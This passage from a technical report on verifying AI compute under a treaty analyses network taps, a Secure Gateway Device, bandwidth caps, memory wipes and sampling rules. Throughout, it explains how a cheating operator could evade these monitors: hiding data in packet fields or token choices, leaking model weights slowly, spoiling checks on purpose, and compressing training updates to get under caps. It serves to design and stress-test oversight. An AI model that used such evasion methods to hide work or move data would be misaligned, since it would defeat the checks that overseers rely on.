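Failed checks vary in seriousness. A Prover who cannot produce plaintext that matches a commitment has failed outright. If the plaintext matches but the rerun gives a different summary, the Prover may have lied about the work or its settings, or a machine may have malfunctioned. If the computers in the room give different results from one another, the check produces no verdict and the parties have to investigate the discrepancy.

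The Verifier needs few checks. According to Cankaya, if 3,000 random checks all pass, the Verifier can be 95% confident that at most about 0.1% of the records are false, however large the data centre. The Verifier can also recheck old commitments with better software, so a Prover who disguises forbidden work today has to guess what future software will detect.

### The Secure Gateway Device

Even if every prompt and answer is genuine, a Prover can hide information in the network data sent with them. Each connection carries a number that the sending computer may choose freely, and choosing between two such numbers conveys one bit. At 1,000 connections a second, this conveys about ten megabytes a day. Recomputation would not expose the hidden message, because no computation determines the number.

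In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a "Secure Gateway Device" that removes this freedom before it hashes the traffic. It would sit just inside the data centre, where the encryption on internet traffic ends. Its "active warden" overwrites every freely chosen field, with zeros where possible. Some fields must stay unpredictable to prevent attackers from hijacking connections, so the warden fills those with random numbers. It keeps a table of the original values so that replies still reach the right customer.

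Whoever supplied the random numbers could hide a message in them, so the Prover and the Verifier generate them jointly. Each side's device picks a number and sends the other a hash commitment to it. Once both have committed, they reveal the numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits are equal and 1 where they differ. Neither side can steer the result, because each commits before it learns the other's number. The devices prepare long lists of these numbers in advance and use them in strict order, so both sides can check that the warden has inserted the right one.

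The warden also holds packets for around ten milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them carry no message. A separate processor hashes the contents in groups whose size the parties agree on. If a group contains 150 packets with one token each (a word or part of a word), and two answers have 120 and 70 tokens, the first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. To answer a challenge to that hash, the Prover would need to supply both prompts. Larger groups mean fewer hashes to store but more work per check. With one hash a month, for example, a single check would require rerunning a month's work.

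The Verifier could also guess the contents of very small groups of packets from their hashes, because a model's vocabulary contains only about 200,000 tokens. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a single Bitcoin-mining chip could guess a meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. Hashing 100 packets at a time prevents this guessing.

The Prover has to store everything that the device hashes. For a data centre with 100,000 GPUs that produces 200 million tokens a second, Cankaya and colleagues estimate 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. Most of the volume is formatting, since each token is sent in a wrapper of about 200 bytes, and better data management could reduce it by orders of magnitude. The privacy risk is harder to reduce. Baker and colleagues note that keeping users' data for verification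 itself puts confidentiality at risk, and a year of customers' conversations would be a tempting target for thieves.

Nobody has built the device. The team simulated its behaviour in software at about 39 megabits a second, and the data centre in their example would need roughly 8,000 times that speed. The device's components are further along. Researchers at Rice University have built an active warden from a programmable network switch that handles 100 gigabits a second, and commercial network cards can process traffic at similar speeds. But according to Cankaya's working paper, a treaty would probably require a warden that uses fixed circuits instead of software, and nobody has made one.

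The device also does not limit incoming hidden messages. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, a plain-language account of the design, Cankaya explains that software cannot easily rewrite customers' prompts without changing their meaning or making the service worse. A Prover could therefore send secret instructions to the cluster and run undeclared work there, though the design makes it hard to get the results out.

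### Limiting the information that nobody can explain

Once the warden has cleaned the packaging, the best remaining place to hide data is the text of the answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software uses random numbers to pick one. A Prover who controls the picks can encode data in the choice of words.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies how to catch an attacker who smuggles out a model's weights in this way. Its defence relies on inference being nearly deterministic. Anyone who reruns the model on the same prompt with the same seed (the starting value for the random numbers) gets almost exactly the same tokens. Small rounding differences between runs leave some uncertainty, which an attacker can exploit.

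Cankaya and colleagues calculate from their results for a model with 30 billion parameters that about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token could escape notice, compared with a maximum of 17 bits when nobody checks. At a data centre with 200,000 GPUs, each generating 2,000 tokens a second, 0.1 bits per token adds up to 40 megabits a second. At that rate, the Prover could send out a one-terabyte model in under three days, compared with about 20 minutes if nobody checked. The estimate assumes that the site runs at full capacity and that the Prover controls every answer. A Prover who disguised messages as hardware failures could send only about one kilobit a day from the same site without raising the normal failure rate.

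Exact recomputation could shrink the 40 megabits to almost nothing. The Prover would have to log details such as the software version and the number of requests the chips processed together. Some developers already use inference software that gives identical results every time.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a proposal for the same 2026 machine-learning conference, ICML, sets out to measure how much information in the outputs remains unexplained. All traffic passes through a "verifier interlock", which records commitments to it. When the Verifier challenges an output, the Prover has to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. In information theory, a token that the computation predicts with probability p leaves room for about log₂(1/p) bits of unexplained information, which is one bit at a probability of 50% and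 about 0.015 bits at 99%. An answer of 1,000 tokens, each predicted with 99% probability, could hide about 15 bits, roughly two letters of text.

With such a measure, the parties would not have to treat a small rounding difference as a violation. They could agree on an allowance of unexplained information and investigate only when an output exceeds it. The interlock also records encrypted traffic, whereas in the basic Secure Gateway Device design, a processor that the Verifier relies on handles the plaintext.

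Someone still has to perform the recomputation on hardware that can handle the Prover's secrets. The proposal offers three arrangements, which place the burden of trust differently:

| Arrangement | What protects the Prover's secrets | What the Verifier has to rely on |
|---|---|---|
| The Prover recomputes inside an enclosure that the Verifier controls | The secrets stay on the Prover's own hardware | The enclosure, which must keep the hardware from receiving outside help |
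| The Verifier recomputes inside an enclosure that the Prover controls | The enclosure, which must let out only the agreed result | Its own hardware |
| The Prover supplies a zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics of the proof | The mathematics of the proof |

The Prover's security service would probably prefer to run the checks on the Prover's own machine, since running them on the Verifier's would put model weights on a rival's machine. The Verifier has the opposite preference, because the Prover could have built its machine to confirm whatever the Prover claims. Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to choose, but they still require far more computation than the work they check.

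### Doing without a jointly trusted chip

Cankaya's working paper describes a design in which both sides' machines do the same work and check each other. Each side trusts only its own chips, and the two sides jointly inspect a few parts that contain no chips.

The fibre splitter is the most important of these. In its simplest form, it is two strands of glass fused together so that some of the light in one passes into the other. It has no transistors or software, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. If that is not enough, either side can remove a splitter without notice, replace it with a spare and take the original to a laboratory.

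The Verifier's tap handles the Prover's traffic and might send out more than hashes, so a splitter gives the Prover a copy of everything the tap sends. The Prover can then recalculate each hash and spot any extra data. This check would miss a message carried in the colour or timing of the light, so the Prover also places a relay on the line that turns the light into electrical signals and then sends fresh light on its own schedule. Because the relay could alter the hashes, another splitter returns a copy of its output to the Verifier's device.

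One-way links need similarly simple parts. The link that carries challenges into the evaluation room has a laser only at the sending end and a light detector only at the receiving end. An optical isolator, which lets light pass in only one direction, sits between them. The Prover monitors both sides of the isolator through splitters, and any light travelling the wrong way is evidence of tampering.

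The evaluation room applies the same principle to whole computers. It contains at least three, with the Prover, the Verifier and a third party each choosing one they trust. All of the computers receive identical inputs and must produce identical outputs before anything leaves the room. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, lets a customer with little computing power hand a machine-learning task to several untrusted providers and guarantees the right result if even one of them is honest. Cankaya's requirement that all the computers agree is better for protecting secrets than for settling disputes, because a single computer with a different output can block a verdict. A guilty Prover could make its own computer produce a different output every time, although each disagreement would lead to an investigation.

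Rerunning a large model requires fast AI chips, which are so complex that a state may not fully trust even the ones it bought for itself. Each party therefore uses a small, simple device to check the work of a fast, untrusted chip. The small device sends the chip the prompt and settings but withholds the answer that the Prover declared. The chip computes an answer, and the small device compares the two. Because a corrupted chip can't copy an answer it hasn't received, it can produce a match only by doing the computation.

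Because the supervising device only compares data and checks signatures, engineers may be able to prove mathematically that its circuits are correct. Cankaya points to TrustGuard, a research prototype in which a small "sentry" checks a processor's work before any output leaves. Its design takes only 3,543 lines of code. But TrustGuard relies on one trusted sentry, so it does not test the arrangement between rivals.

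The cross-checks work only if the machines do not share a flaw. Cankaya asks for components from different supply chains, but three independent sources of fast hardware will be hard to find because TSMC dominates the manufacture of advanced AI chips. Slower chips from other manufacturers would partly solve this, since the room reruns only a small sample of the work and the results are not urgent.

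### How much a slow leak gives away

No design can guarantee that not a single bit escapes. How much that matters depends on who receives the bits and what they describe.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is 8 trillion bits and would take about 250 years to leave the data centre at 1 kilobit a second. However, a 10,000-character note describing a better training method is about 80,000 bits and would leave in 80 seconds. Reporting which of two methods worked better takes a single bit. A tap that limits leaks to 1 kilobit a second would therefore stop a Prover from removing a secretly trained trillion-parameter model, but not from using the monitored chips for secret research.

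Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest closing it with separate checks on how busy the chips are. If the declared work accounts for all of a cluster's time and capacity, none is left for secret experiments. Baker and colleagues warn that a Prover could make room for such experiments by inflating its declarations. It could claim to have run a job more often than it did, or submit code with useless steps that it never executed. They consider the useless steps the hardest form of inflation to deal with.

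The Prover can tolerate much less leakage to the Verifier. The Verifier's computer in the evaluation room works directly on weights, training data and customers' records, and Cankaya warns that even a few bits could matter, since one bit is enough to reveal whether a particular military customer uses a particular model. A Verifier who wrote the compliance-checking programs alone could also make them search for secrets. In Cankaya's design, the small supervising devices can refuse any program not signed by both sides.

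A malicious computer in the room could also leak information by failing on purpose. If it gives a wrong result, the cross-check blocks the verdict, and the Verifier outside notices that no answer has arrived. Cankaya counts this as one bit per fault and proposes a limit on the number of faults. The true figure may be higher, because if the computer can choose which one of 1,000 checks to spoil, its choice conveys about ten bits. At two faults a month, leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take more than ten years at one bit per fault, but only 13 months at ten bits per fault. The limit on faults must therefore account for the number of checks the Verifier makes.

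The evaluation room might be as small as three server racks, so the Prover could guard it far more strictly than a whole data centre. But a country with many data centres would need many such rooms, each of which could leak secrets. It could build a few shared rooms instead, but then its secrets would have to leave the buildings where they are now kept.

### Simple capture, complicated evaluation

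Advocates of network taps cite simplicity as one of their main advantages, and this is largely true of the capture equipment. It can use fixed circuits, with no software to attack, and it never has to interpret packet contents. The German stock exchange already uses 60 commercial devices to copy, timestamp and store its network traffic, although it does not have to defend them against a hostile state.

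The capture equipment can be this simple because the difficult work happens in the evaluation room, as Cankaya acknowledges. Computers there have to reassemble files from fragments, reproduce computations that ran on different hardware, and run checking programs that change whenever the rules do. Software can determine whether a model is on an approved list, but deciding whether an answer helped someone commit fraud requires judgement. Cankaya suggests that AI "inspector agents" could decide such cases, provided they can resist instructions hidden in the text they examine.

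Cankaya has not settled how to power the room without opening a new path for leaks, how to feed in data securely, or where to put the Verifier's end of the line. It is also unclear how much of a data centre's ordinary traffic anyone could recompute. Logs, remote sessions and equipment readings all pass through the taps, and the rules would have to limit any traffic the Prover cannot reproduce.

Estimates of how quickly taps could be deployed should therefore treat capture and evaluation separately. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration gateway in a few months. States could install such devices and start collecting commitments before agreeing on an evaluation room, and the Verifier could check the early records later. Until then, a Prover would face only the threat of a future check, which is credible only if the Prover has logged the settings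 needed for recomputation from the start.

### Information that bypasses the taps

The taps are useless if information can leave the servers by another route. Electronic equipment has many side channels, including radio emissions and signals on power lines, and a state might hide transmitters inside its servers. This objection is serious because the design relies entirely on controlling what leaves the servers and does nothing to control what happens on the chips.

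MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) argues that it is enough to keep side channels below a few kilobits a second, which is much cheaper than eliminating them. At 5 kilobits a second, sending out a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years, and chips in separate groups could not exchange data fast enough to train a model together in the normal way. The paper proposes combining cheap metal enclosures, sensors, deliberate noise and unannounced inspections, and estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% of the cost of the cluster. The Verifier needs to catch a covert adversary only once, so the adversary would have to get past all of these defences every time it sent a message.

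The reply is based on a three-week survey of published research, and nobody has tested the combined defence on a working cluster. Cankaya is unsure whether even taking equipment apart would reliably expose the best-hidden devices, and adds that existing high-grade protection, such as power filters for secret government facilities, is made in small numbers with much manual work, so manufacturers would need designs suited to mass production. Tolerating a few kilobits a second also has the weakness described above, because at 5 kilobits a second the note on a better training method would leave in 16 seconds.

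### Telling a fault from a violation

When a check fails, the cause may be cheating, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory, or checking software that handled an unusual case incorrectly. A Prover that cheats can therefore blame a malfunction, but if the Verifier treats every malfunction as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction as an example of what can happen when a government acts on ambiguous technical evidence.

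Cankaya proposes testing the system thoroughly before deployment, so that both sides know the usual false alarms and their causes. The two sides would also agree in advance on a series of escalating responses. Each step would require the Prover to disclose more, and the last would end in a finding of either error or malice. Cankaya does not specify the steps and regards them as partly a political matter.

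Testing helps because it establishes a normal rate of failure. If honest equipment fails one check in 100,000 and the Verifier makes 10,000 checks a day, it should expect about three failures a month. A Prover who falsifies one record in 10,000 would add about 30 more, too many to put down to chance. One who falsifies only one record in a million would add about one failure every three months and would probably go unnoticed. At a site that handles a billion requests a day, that still allows 1,000 forbidden requests a day. The rate of honest faults sets a lower limit on the cheating that the Verifier can detect, and more checks lower that limit only slowly, because they also produce more false alarms.

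The parties can write rules that remove some excuses. A Prover can keep several copies of its records, so the agreement could treat any missing record as a violation, whatever the cause. Exact recomputation would make most mismatches easier to explain. Neither measure helps much with judgements about how someone used an approved model, where the checking software will make mistakes. Cankaya considers the secret use of approved models for forbidden purposes the hardest violation to detect. It is also the violation that a Prover could most easily dismiss as a false alarm.

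## Calculations on bandwidth limits and memory wipes

The simplest physical scheme limits traffic without inspecting it. Inspectors remove the backend network, or split it into small separate sections, and cap the amount of data that can pass between each group of servers and everything else. Prompts and answers fit under the cap, but the updates that chips exchange during training do not. The Verifier only has to confirm that there are no other cables and that the cap holds.

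Scher and Thiergart developed the idea in 2024 from a suggestion by Kulp and colleagues that manufacturers could sell AI chips in fixed sets, with the chips in each set closely linked to each other and unable to connect to more. Scher and Thiergart moved the restriction from the chips to the network equipment, so it can be retrofitted.

### The gap between text and training updates

The worked example is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, or weights, running on groups of 128 H100 chips. In ordinary training, the groups pool their corrections about once every 6.2 seconds. At two bytes per parameter, each group has to send and receive about 810 gigabytes every time, or about 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. For inference, the same 128 chips could read at most about 40,000 prompt tokens a second. Identifying a token takes 17 bits, so inference needs about 85 kilobytes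 a second, and training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth.

Scher and Thiergart assumed that a cheat would narrow this gap by sending updates a hundred times less often and compressing them a hundredfold, which would still require 13.1 megabytes a second. They suggested a cap of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) a second, which would make even this run about 100 times slower. They also considered a cheat who spreads the layers of one huge model over many groups, so that the groups exchange intermediate results instead of updates. Under the same cap, that run would process about 12.5 tokens a second, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression, compared with 2.6 million a second when Meta trained Llama.

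Removing the backend would achieve little without a cap on the frontend. A calculation posted online in July 2026 put a rack's frontend bandwidth at about 1 terabyte a second and its backend bandwidth at about 4. Its author claims no expertise and took both figures from a chatbot, but they are roughly right. NVIDIA's deployment guide *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN DPU Service* rates one BlueField-3 network card at 400 gigabits a second, so 18 such cards would give a rack 0.9 terabytes a second. On the backend, 72 GPUs at 400 gigabits a second each have a total of 3.6 terabytes a second, although the newer Vera Rubin rack has 14.4. At 1 terabyte a second, a trillion-parameter update with one byte per parameter would take one second to leave through the frontend.

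The July calculation therefore caps each rack at 10 megabytes a second. The same update then takes 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. If a training step normally takes ten seconds, ordinary training becomes about 10,000 times slower.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026), a project that Scher supervised, measured the gap on two servers with two older A100 GPUs each. Training runs on models of 3.7 and 8 billion parameters sent 1 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers, while a 70-billion-parameter model answering prompts sent about 10 kilobytes a second. A cap of 1 megabyte a second easily separated the two. The result supports the arithmetic, but four GPUs are a poor guide to traffic in a large data centre.

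### Training that communicates less

The main objection to the scheme is that training can be done with less communication. In DiLoCo, a method from 2023, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps. It then sends only the total change in its weights, and the groups average their changes. With 500 steps between exchanges, the groups communicate 500 times less often than if they exchanged after every step. The copies drift apart between exchanges, and *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes a poorer averaged model as the trade-off for communicating less. Researchers are still loosening the requirements. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), the groups' copies only have to agree approximately after each exchange, and the models learn about as well as with DiLoCo.

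*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports using a related method to train a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections. Up to 20 groups contributed at a time, each with at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 GPUs. Each group trained for 30 steps, about 20 minutes, and then sent only the largest 1 in 64 of its changes to the parameters. It rounded each of these to two bits and added 12 bits to identify the parameter. It carried the unsent changes over to the next round. The update was 146 times smaller than a full one at 32 bits per parameter.

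The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, but it did worse on several other tests. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and the two models were trained on different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about a twentieth of the EU's threshold.

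With Covenant's compression, an update for a trillion-parameter model shrinks to about 27 gigabytes and takes 46 minutes to send at 10 megabytes a second. If an update is sent every thirty steps and each step takes ten seconds, there are five minutes of training between updates. The cap would then slow training roughly tenfold instead of 10,000-fold.

The tenfold figure is probably too low, because it leaves out the time needed to download updates. In Covenant, every group downloaded the updates of all the others. If 20 capped racks did this with a trillion-parameter model, each would have to download about 520 gigabytes per round, which would take 14 hours and slow training more than 170-fold. A server outside the racks could combine the updates first, but each rack selects different parameters, so the combined update would be much larger than any single one. The Prover would have to compress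 it again and lose more detail. Results with 20 groups are also weak evidence of how well the method would work in a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, which has about 1,400 racks of 72.

Covenant's communication figures also need caution. Lidin and colleagues report that each exchange took 70 seconds, so the GPUs were computing 94.5% of the time. But at their compression ratio, an update of the 72-billion-parameter model is about 2 gigabytes, which would take more than two minutes to send over the 110-megabit-per-second uplink they assume, unless each group had several such links. This discrepancy does not affect the tenfold estimate, which depends only on the compression and the number of steps.

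### How tight the cap should be

Proposed bandwidth caps differ by a factor of more than 1,000. They range from the 100 kilobytes a second per rack considered in Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* to the 1 gigabit a second allowed in *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design from Lucid Computing, which develops verification technology. The table shows how long a trillion-parameter update would take to send under each cap, first at one byte per parameter and then with Covenant's compression.

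| Proposal | Cap in each direction | Full update | Compressed update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer | 100 KB/s per rack | 116 days | 3.2 days |
| Scher and Thiergart | 125 KB/s per 128 GPUs | 93 days | 2.5 days |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 1 MB/s per server | 12 days | 7.6 hours |
| The July calculation | 10 MB/s per rack | 28 hours | 46 minutes |
| Lucid Computing | 125 MB/s per rack | 2.2 hours | 3.6 minutes |

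The slowdown needed depends on how many chips the Prover has hidden elsewhere. Clymer thinks it would be hard to rule out that a state had diverted 5% of its chips to secret data centres. In that case, slowing the declared 95% by a factor of 19 would make them no more useful for training than the hidden 5%, and further slowdown would have diminishing benefits. If only 0.1% were hidden, the same reasoning would justify a slowdown by a factor of about 1,000. A tenfold slowdown would be too small in both cases.

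Lucid's bandwidth cap is so loose that a compressed update passes in less time than the five minutes of computing between exchanges. The design therefore relies on limiting memory and routing requests randomly. Training takes several times as much memory as inference, because the chips also have to store corrections and running averages for each parameter. Lucid would limit each rack to the memory needed to serve a model of about 6 trillion parameters, which it estimates is the size of a current leading model. Training a model ten times larger would take the memory of 36 to 71 such racks, which would have to exchange intermediate results constantly. A router would send every incoming request to a random rack, so with 100 racks, a message meant for a particular one would have a 1% chance of reaching it.

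Lucid Computing estimates that these measures together would make training the larger model at least 350 times more expensive. An AI system produced the estimate, and when Lucid published it, the company had not built the design or let anyone attack it. Lucid concedes that the design protects less well against training models smaller than today's largest. A trillion-parameter model might fit into a single rack even during training, in which case neither obstacle would hinder training much.

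Smaller models are a problem for tighter caps as well. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried to get DiLoCo past their monitor by training an 8-billion-parameter model with 500 steps between exchanges. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each exchange caused a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, which set off the alarm. They did not compress the updates, but with Covenant's compression, each update would be about 220 megabytes and would take less than four minutes to send under a cap of 1 megabyte a second. A model that small is far from the leading ones, but a Prover could train thousands of them in separate racks for secret research.

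Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem because most of it is inference. Clymer describes a Prover that uses its declared racks to generate attempts at tasks and a small secret site to update the weights. He thinks bandwidth limits alone might barely slow such training. But the Prover would still have to send each new version of the model to the declared racks within the bandwidth cap, and the racks would have to keep it.

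### Wiping the memory

A memory wipe erases whatever a rack has accumulated and lets the operator reload only an approved model. Together with a cap, it limits how far a rack can depart from that model. The amount of new data that can enter a rack between two wipes is at most

cap × time between wipes.

At 10 megabytes a second and one wipe a day, a rack can download at most 864 gigabytes between wipes, slightly less than a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. A rack in secret training would lose its copy of the model every day and could never finish downloading it again unless the Prover compressed it. It would also lose the running averages that guide training, which DiLoCo normally keeps from one round to the next. By Lucid's figures, the full state of a trillion-parameter training run takes 8 to 16 terabytes, which would take 9 to 19 days to restore at 10 megabytes a second.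 Without wipes, the Prover could build up that state once and then send only small changes.

Wipes are less effective against small changes to an approved model. LoRA, a common shortcut, trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the rest unchanged, so the Prover would have much less to reload after a wipe. In Clymer's example, a 3-gigabyte component of a larger model would take more than eight hours to enter a rack at 100 kilobytes a second, but only five minutes at 10 megabytes a second. He recommends wipes every few minutes because a Prover might divide its model into even smaller components.

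The Verifier cannot trust the machine to wipe its memory on request, so *Memory Wipes*, a report by the engineering company Amodo Design on its first experiments, uses a procedure called a proof of secure erasure. The Verifier sends a random starting number, from which the machine calculates a long series of labels and writes them into all the memory it can reach. Each label is a hash that depends on earlier labels. The Verifier then asks for the labels at random locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer. A machine that had kept a secret file would lack the labels that belonged in that space and would have to recalculate them.

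The procedure is secure only if that recalculation is too slow. The processor in Amodo's test could calculate 40,900 hashes in a millisecond. Amodo therefore arranged the labels so that recalculating any label the Verifier might ask for would take at least 65,536 hashes. This also slows down filling the memory, because the machine has to calculate many intermediate labels that it does not keep. Filling 130 gibibytes (about 140 gigabytes) in one piece would take 61 hours, but dividing the memory into smaller pieces, each with its own series of labels, greatly reduces the time.

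Amodo Design first ran the procedure on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and wiped more than 1,900 megabytes of the board's 2 gigabytes of working memory. It then measured how fast a server with H200 GPUs could calculate labels, and estimated from these speeds that one tray of a GB200 rack would need 43 minutes, not counting its drives. A 1-terabyte solid-state drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes a second slowed sharply after the first 12 gigabytes and took an hour and 35 minutes to fill. At that rate, a system with 15 terabytes of storage would take about 24 hours.

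Amodo scaled up the 24-hour figure from a single slow drive and tested neither a rack nor a GB200 tray, but some commentators have taken it as a measurement for a whole rack and concluded that more than 100 terabytes stayed unwiped. Amodo thinks the memory that cannot be wiped should total less than 1 gibibyte. The 100-terabyte figure seems to refer to spare capacity that drives hide from the computer, which a Prover might reach by rewriting the drive's firmware. If so, the two estimates measure different things, and the larger one matters more against a state. Clymer calculates that a wipe has to cover more than 99.99% of a rack's memory to leave no room for even a 1-gigabyte model.

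Moving the drives out of the racks would avoid both the delay and the hidden capacity. After each wipe, a fast link would load an approved model from storage that the Verifier can check. If all the trays worked in parallel, a rack might take about as long as a single tray, 43 minutes. Amodo has not yet studied what such a data centre would look like or worked out how to wipe the network switches, which have their own memory.

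All the memory in a rack has to be full at the same moment, or the Prover could move a secret file from one tray to another. Different racks can be wiped at different times, because the bandwidth cap prevents them from exchanging much data. One wipe a day would take up about 3% of a rack's computing time, and one every eight hours about 9%. Clymer's wipes every few minutes are not feasible at this speed, so for now a wipe can compensate only for a small leak through a tight bandwidth cap.

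### What a tight cap would cost legitimate services

A bandwidth cap that was generous in 2024 may already be too tight for text. Scher and Thiergart's cap of 85 kilobytes a second assumed about 300 tokens per GPU per second. For a newer model on newer hardware, Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume up to 10,000. A rack of 72 GPUs would then need 1.4 megabytes a second, more than ten times Scher and Thiergart's cap. Lucid Computing puts the peak at 5 to 6 megabytes a second, including encryption and formatting. Average use is far lower. Clymer calculates about 20 kilobytes a second per rack, using Google's published token counts and an estimate of how many chips it has. An operator could queue requests at busy times to stay under the cap, but customers would notice the delay.

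Images need more bandwidth than text. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test system generated one image every two seconds, traffic peaked at 700 kilobytes a second, close to their limit for a single server. Short videos caused less traffic than images because each took so long to compute, but a production system that generates video faster or at a higher resolution could exceed a cap designed for text.

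Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen have the opposite pattern, with large inputs and small outputs. If a rack serves 1,000 such agents and each receives a 200-kilobyte screenshot every five seconds, the rack takes in 40 megabytes a second. This is within the 30 to 60 that Lucid expects for work with many images. A cap that allows this would also let Clymer's 3-gigabyte component enter in 75 seconds, so the parties should set separate limits for each direction. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting most groups of chips to text and supervising the few that handle images or video more closely, which could include recomputing their outputs.

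Loading a model is a problem for every service. Under Scher and Thiergart's cap, loading Llama would take 75 days, so they propose a physical switch that opens a fast connection about once every 48 hours. But a secret training run could use the same connection. Clymer cites research in which developers trained parts of a model separately for the equivalent of about four days on a 100-GPU server before merging them, so an unsupervised connection every two days would be more than enough for such a run. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's safer alternative, a server that the Verifier trusts would receive the weights first and pass them on only after checking that they are on an approved list.

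Operators would also have to reorganise their software. Many now move the stored intermediate results of long conversations between racks over the backend. Without the backend, they would have to keep each conversation in one place or recalculate those results, and Lucid's random router rules out keeping conversations in one place. Its design also moves web searches, code execution and other tools out of the racks, so every tool result returns as a new request with the whole conversation attached. Lucid Computing expects modest changes for ordinary chatbots but serious disruption for researchers who modify models or debug software directly on the machines.

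### Speed, equipment, simplicity and robustness

The strongest argument for a cap is that neither side has to reveal its secrets. The traffic can stay encrypted, and the Verifier learns only its volume, which may show how busy a site is and something about the type of model. A wipe reveals nothing about the data it destroys. No weights or customer records have to enter an evaluation room, so the Prover's security service has much less reason to object than it would to network taps. Plan A, a staged proposal for slowing AI development, includes both measures.

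The equipment is mostly ordinary. Data centres already contain devices that limit traffic, and according to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, Anthropic limits outgoing traffic to make its models harder to steal. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that a verifiable limiter would take less than two years, and Clymer thinks that states could install secure limiters with a year's preparation. Lucid suggests connecting two limiters in series, one from each side, so that the stricter limit applies and neither side has to trust the other's device. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's software monitor would take only a few weeks of engineering work, but it runs on the Prover's own machines, and they call it trivially easy to deceive. The monitor might suit a company that wants to reassure its own government. Memory wipes are less developed, as nobody has demonstrated one on a full AI rack.

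Day-to-day operation would be simpler than with taps, because there are no records to store and no computations to repeat. The work would shift to physical security, especially finding added cables and hidden transmitters. A hidden link would do more damage here than in a scheme that also checks what the chips compute. At 500 megabits a second, the speed of a good mobile connection, it would carry data at 500 times Scher and Thiergart's cap.

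Against a state, a bandwidth cap works best as a barrier to training very large models from scratch. It is weaker against reinforcement learning and small experiments, and it cannot distinguish an approved model from a forbidden one. The margin for setting the cap is also likely to shrink, because better compression requires a lower cap while faster chips and richer media require a higher one.

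## Calculations on how much work must be rechecked

A Verifier can use recomputation, but not a bandwidth cap, to tell an approved model from a forbidden one. Rerunning everything would require a second data centre as large as the first, so in designs that use recomputation the Verifier rechecks only a random sample. Simple statistics give the required sample size. The conclusions the Verifier can draw from a clean sample depend on how the Prover keeps its records and on what the agreement allows.

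### The sampling rule

Call a record false if the declared work did not produce the recorded output, and suppose that a share p of all records is false. A record drawn at random is true with probability 1 − p, so n independent draws all turn out true with probability (1 − p)^n. Shavit's calculation for chip inspections used the same expression to find the chance of catching a violation. A Verifier who has just seen n clean checks wants to know how large p could still be. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives the largest share that would produce a clean result at least one time in 20:

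p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean checks, the Verifier can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the records are false. After 3,000, the limit is about 0.1%, the figure Cankaya uses.

The rule applies only if every check passes. If one of 3,000 checks fails and nobody can tell whether a faulty machine caused the failure, the limit rises from 0.10% to about 0.16%.

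The size of the fleet does not appear in the formula, because the chance of drawing a false record at random depends only on the share of records that are false. If 1% are false, the chance is 1% whether there are a million records or 17 billion. For the same reason, an opinion poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one.

However, the amount of forbidden work usually matters most for a treaty, and the same share of a larger fleet's work is a larger amount. A fleet of 200,000 GPUs might handle 17 billion requests a day. Even if 3,000 checks a day all came out clean, up to 17 million of that day's records could still be false.

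To limit the number of false records instead of their share, the Verifier has to check a fixed fraction of all records. If it rechecks one record in 1,000, a Prover with 3,000 false records has a 5% chance of escaping detection, however large the site. In the same fleet, this takes 17 million checks a day. If the checking machines were poorly suited to the Prover's software and each rerun used ten times as much computing power as the original work, the checks would still need only about 1% of the fleet's capacity.

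Large training runs are easier to hit than single requests. A run just below the EU's threshold would occupy 314 H100s for a year, or 0.3% of a fleet of 100,000. If the Prover disguised it as other work, about 950 checks spread over the year would have a 95% chance of hitting it. For the same chance in a fleet of ten million chips, the Verifier would need about 95,000 checks, or 260 a day.

### Records that are complete and fixed in advance

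The calculation assumes that the Prover commits to its records before it learns which ones the Verifier will check. Otherwise it could write honest records for those and falsify the rest. The Prover must also divide the traffic into jobs before the Verifier chooses, or it could search for a grouping that makes suspicious traffic look innocent. A rule fixed beforehand, such as starting a new job at every agreed marker in the traffic, makes this harder.

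The Verifier must also pick jobs unpredictably, and the chance of picking a job should be proportional to the computing time it took. If every record were equally likely to be picked, the Prover could put a month of secret training into one record among billions.

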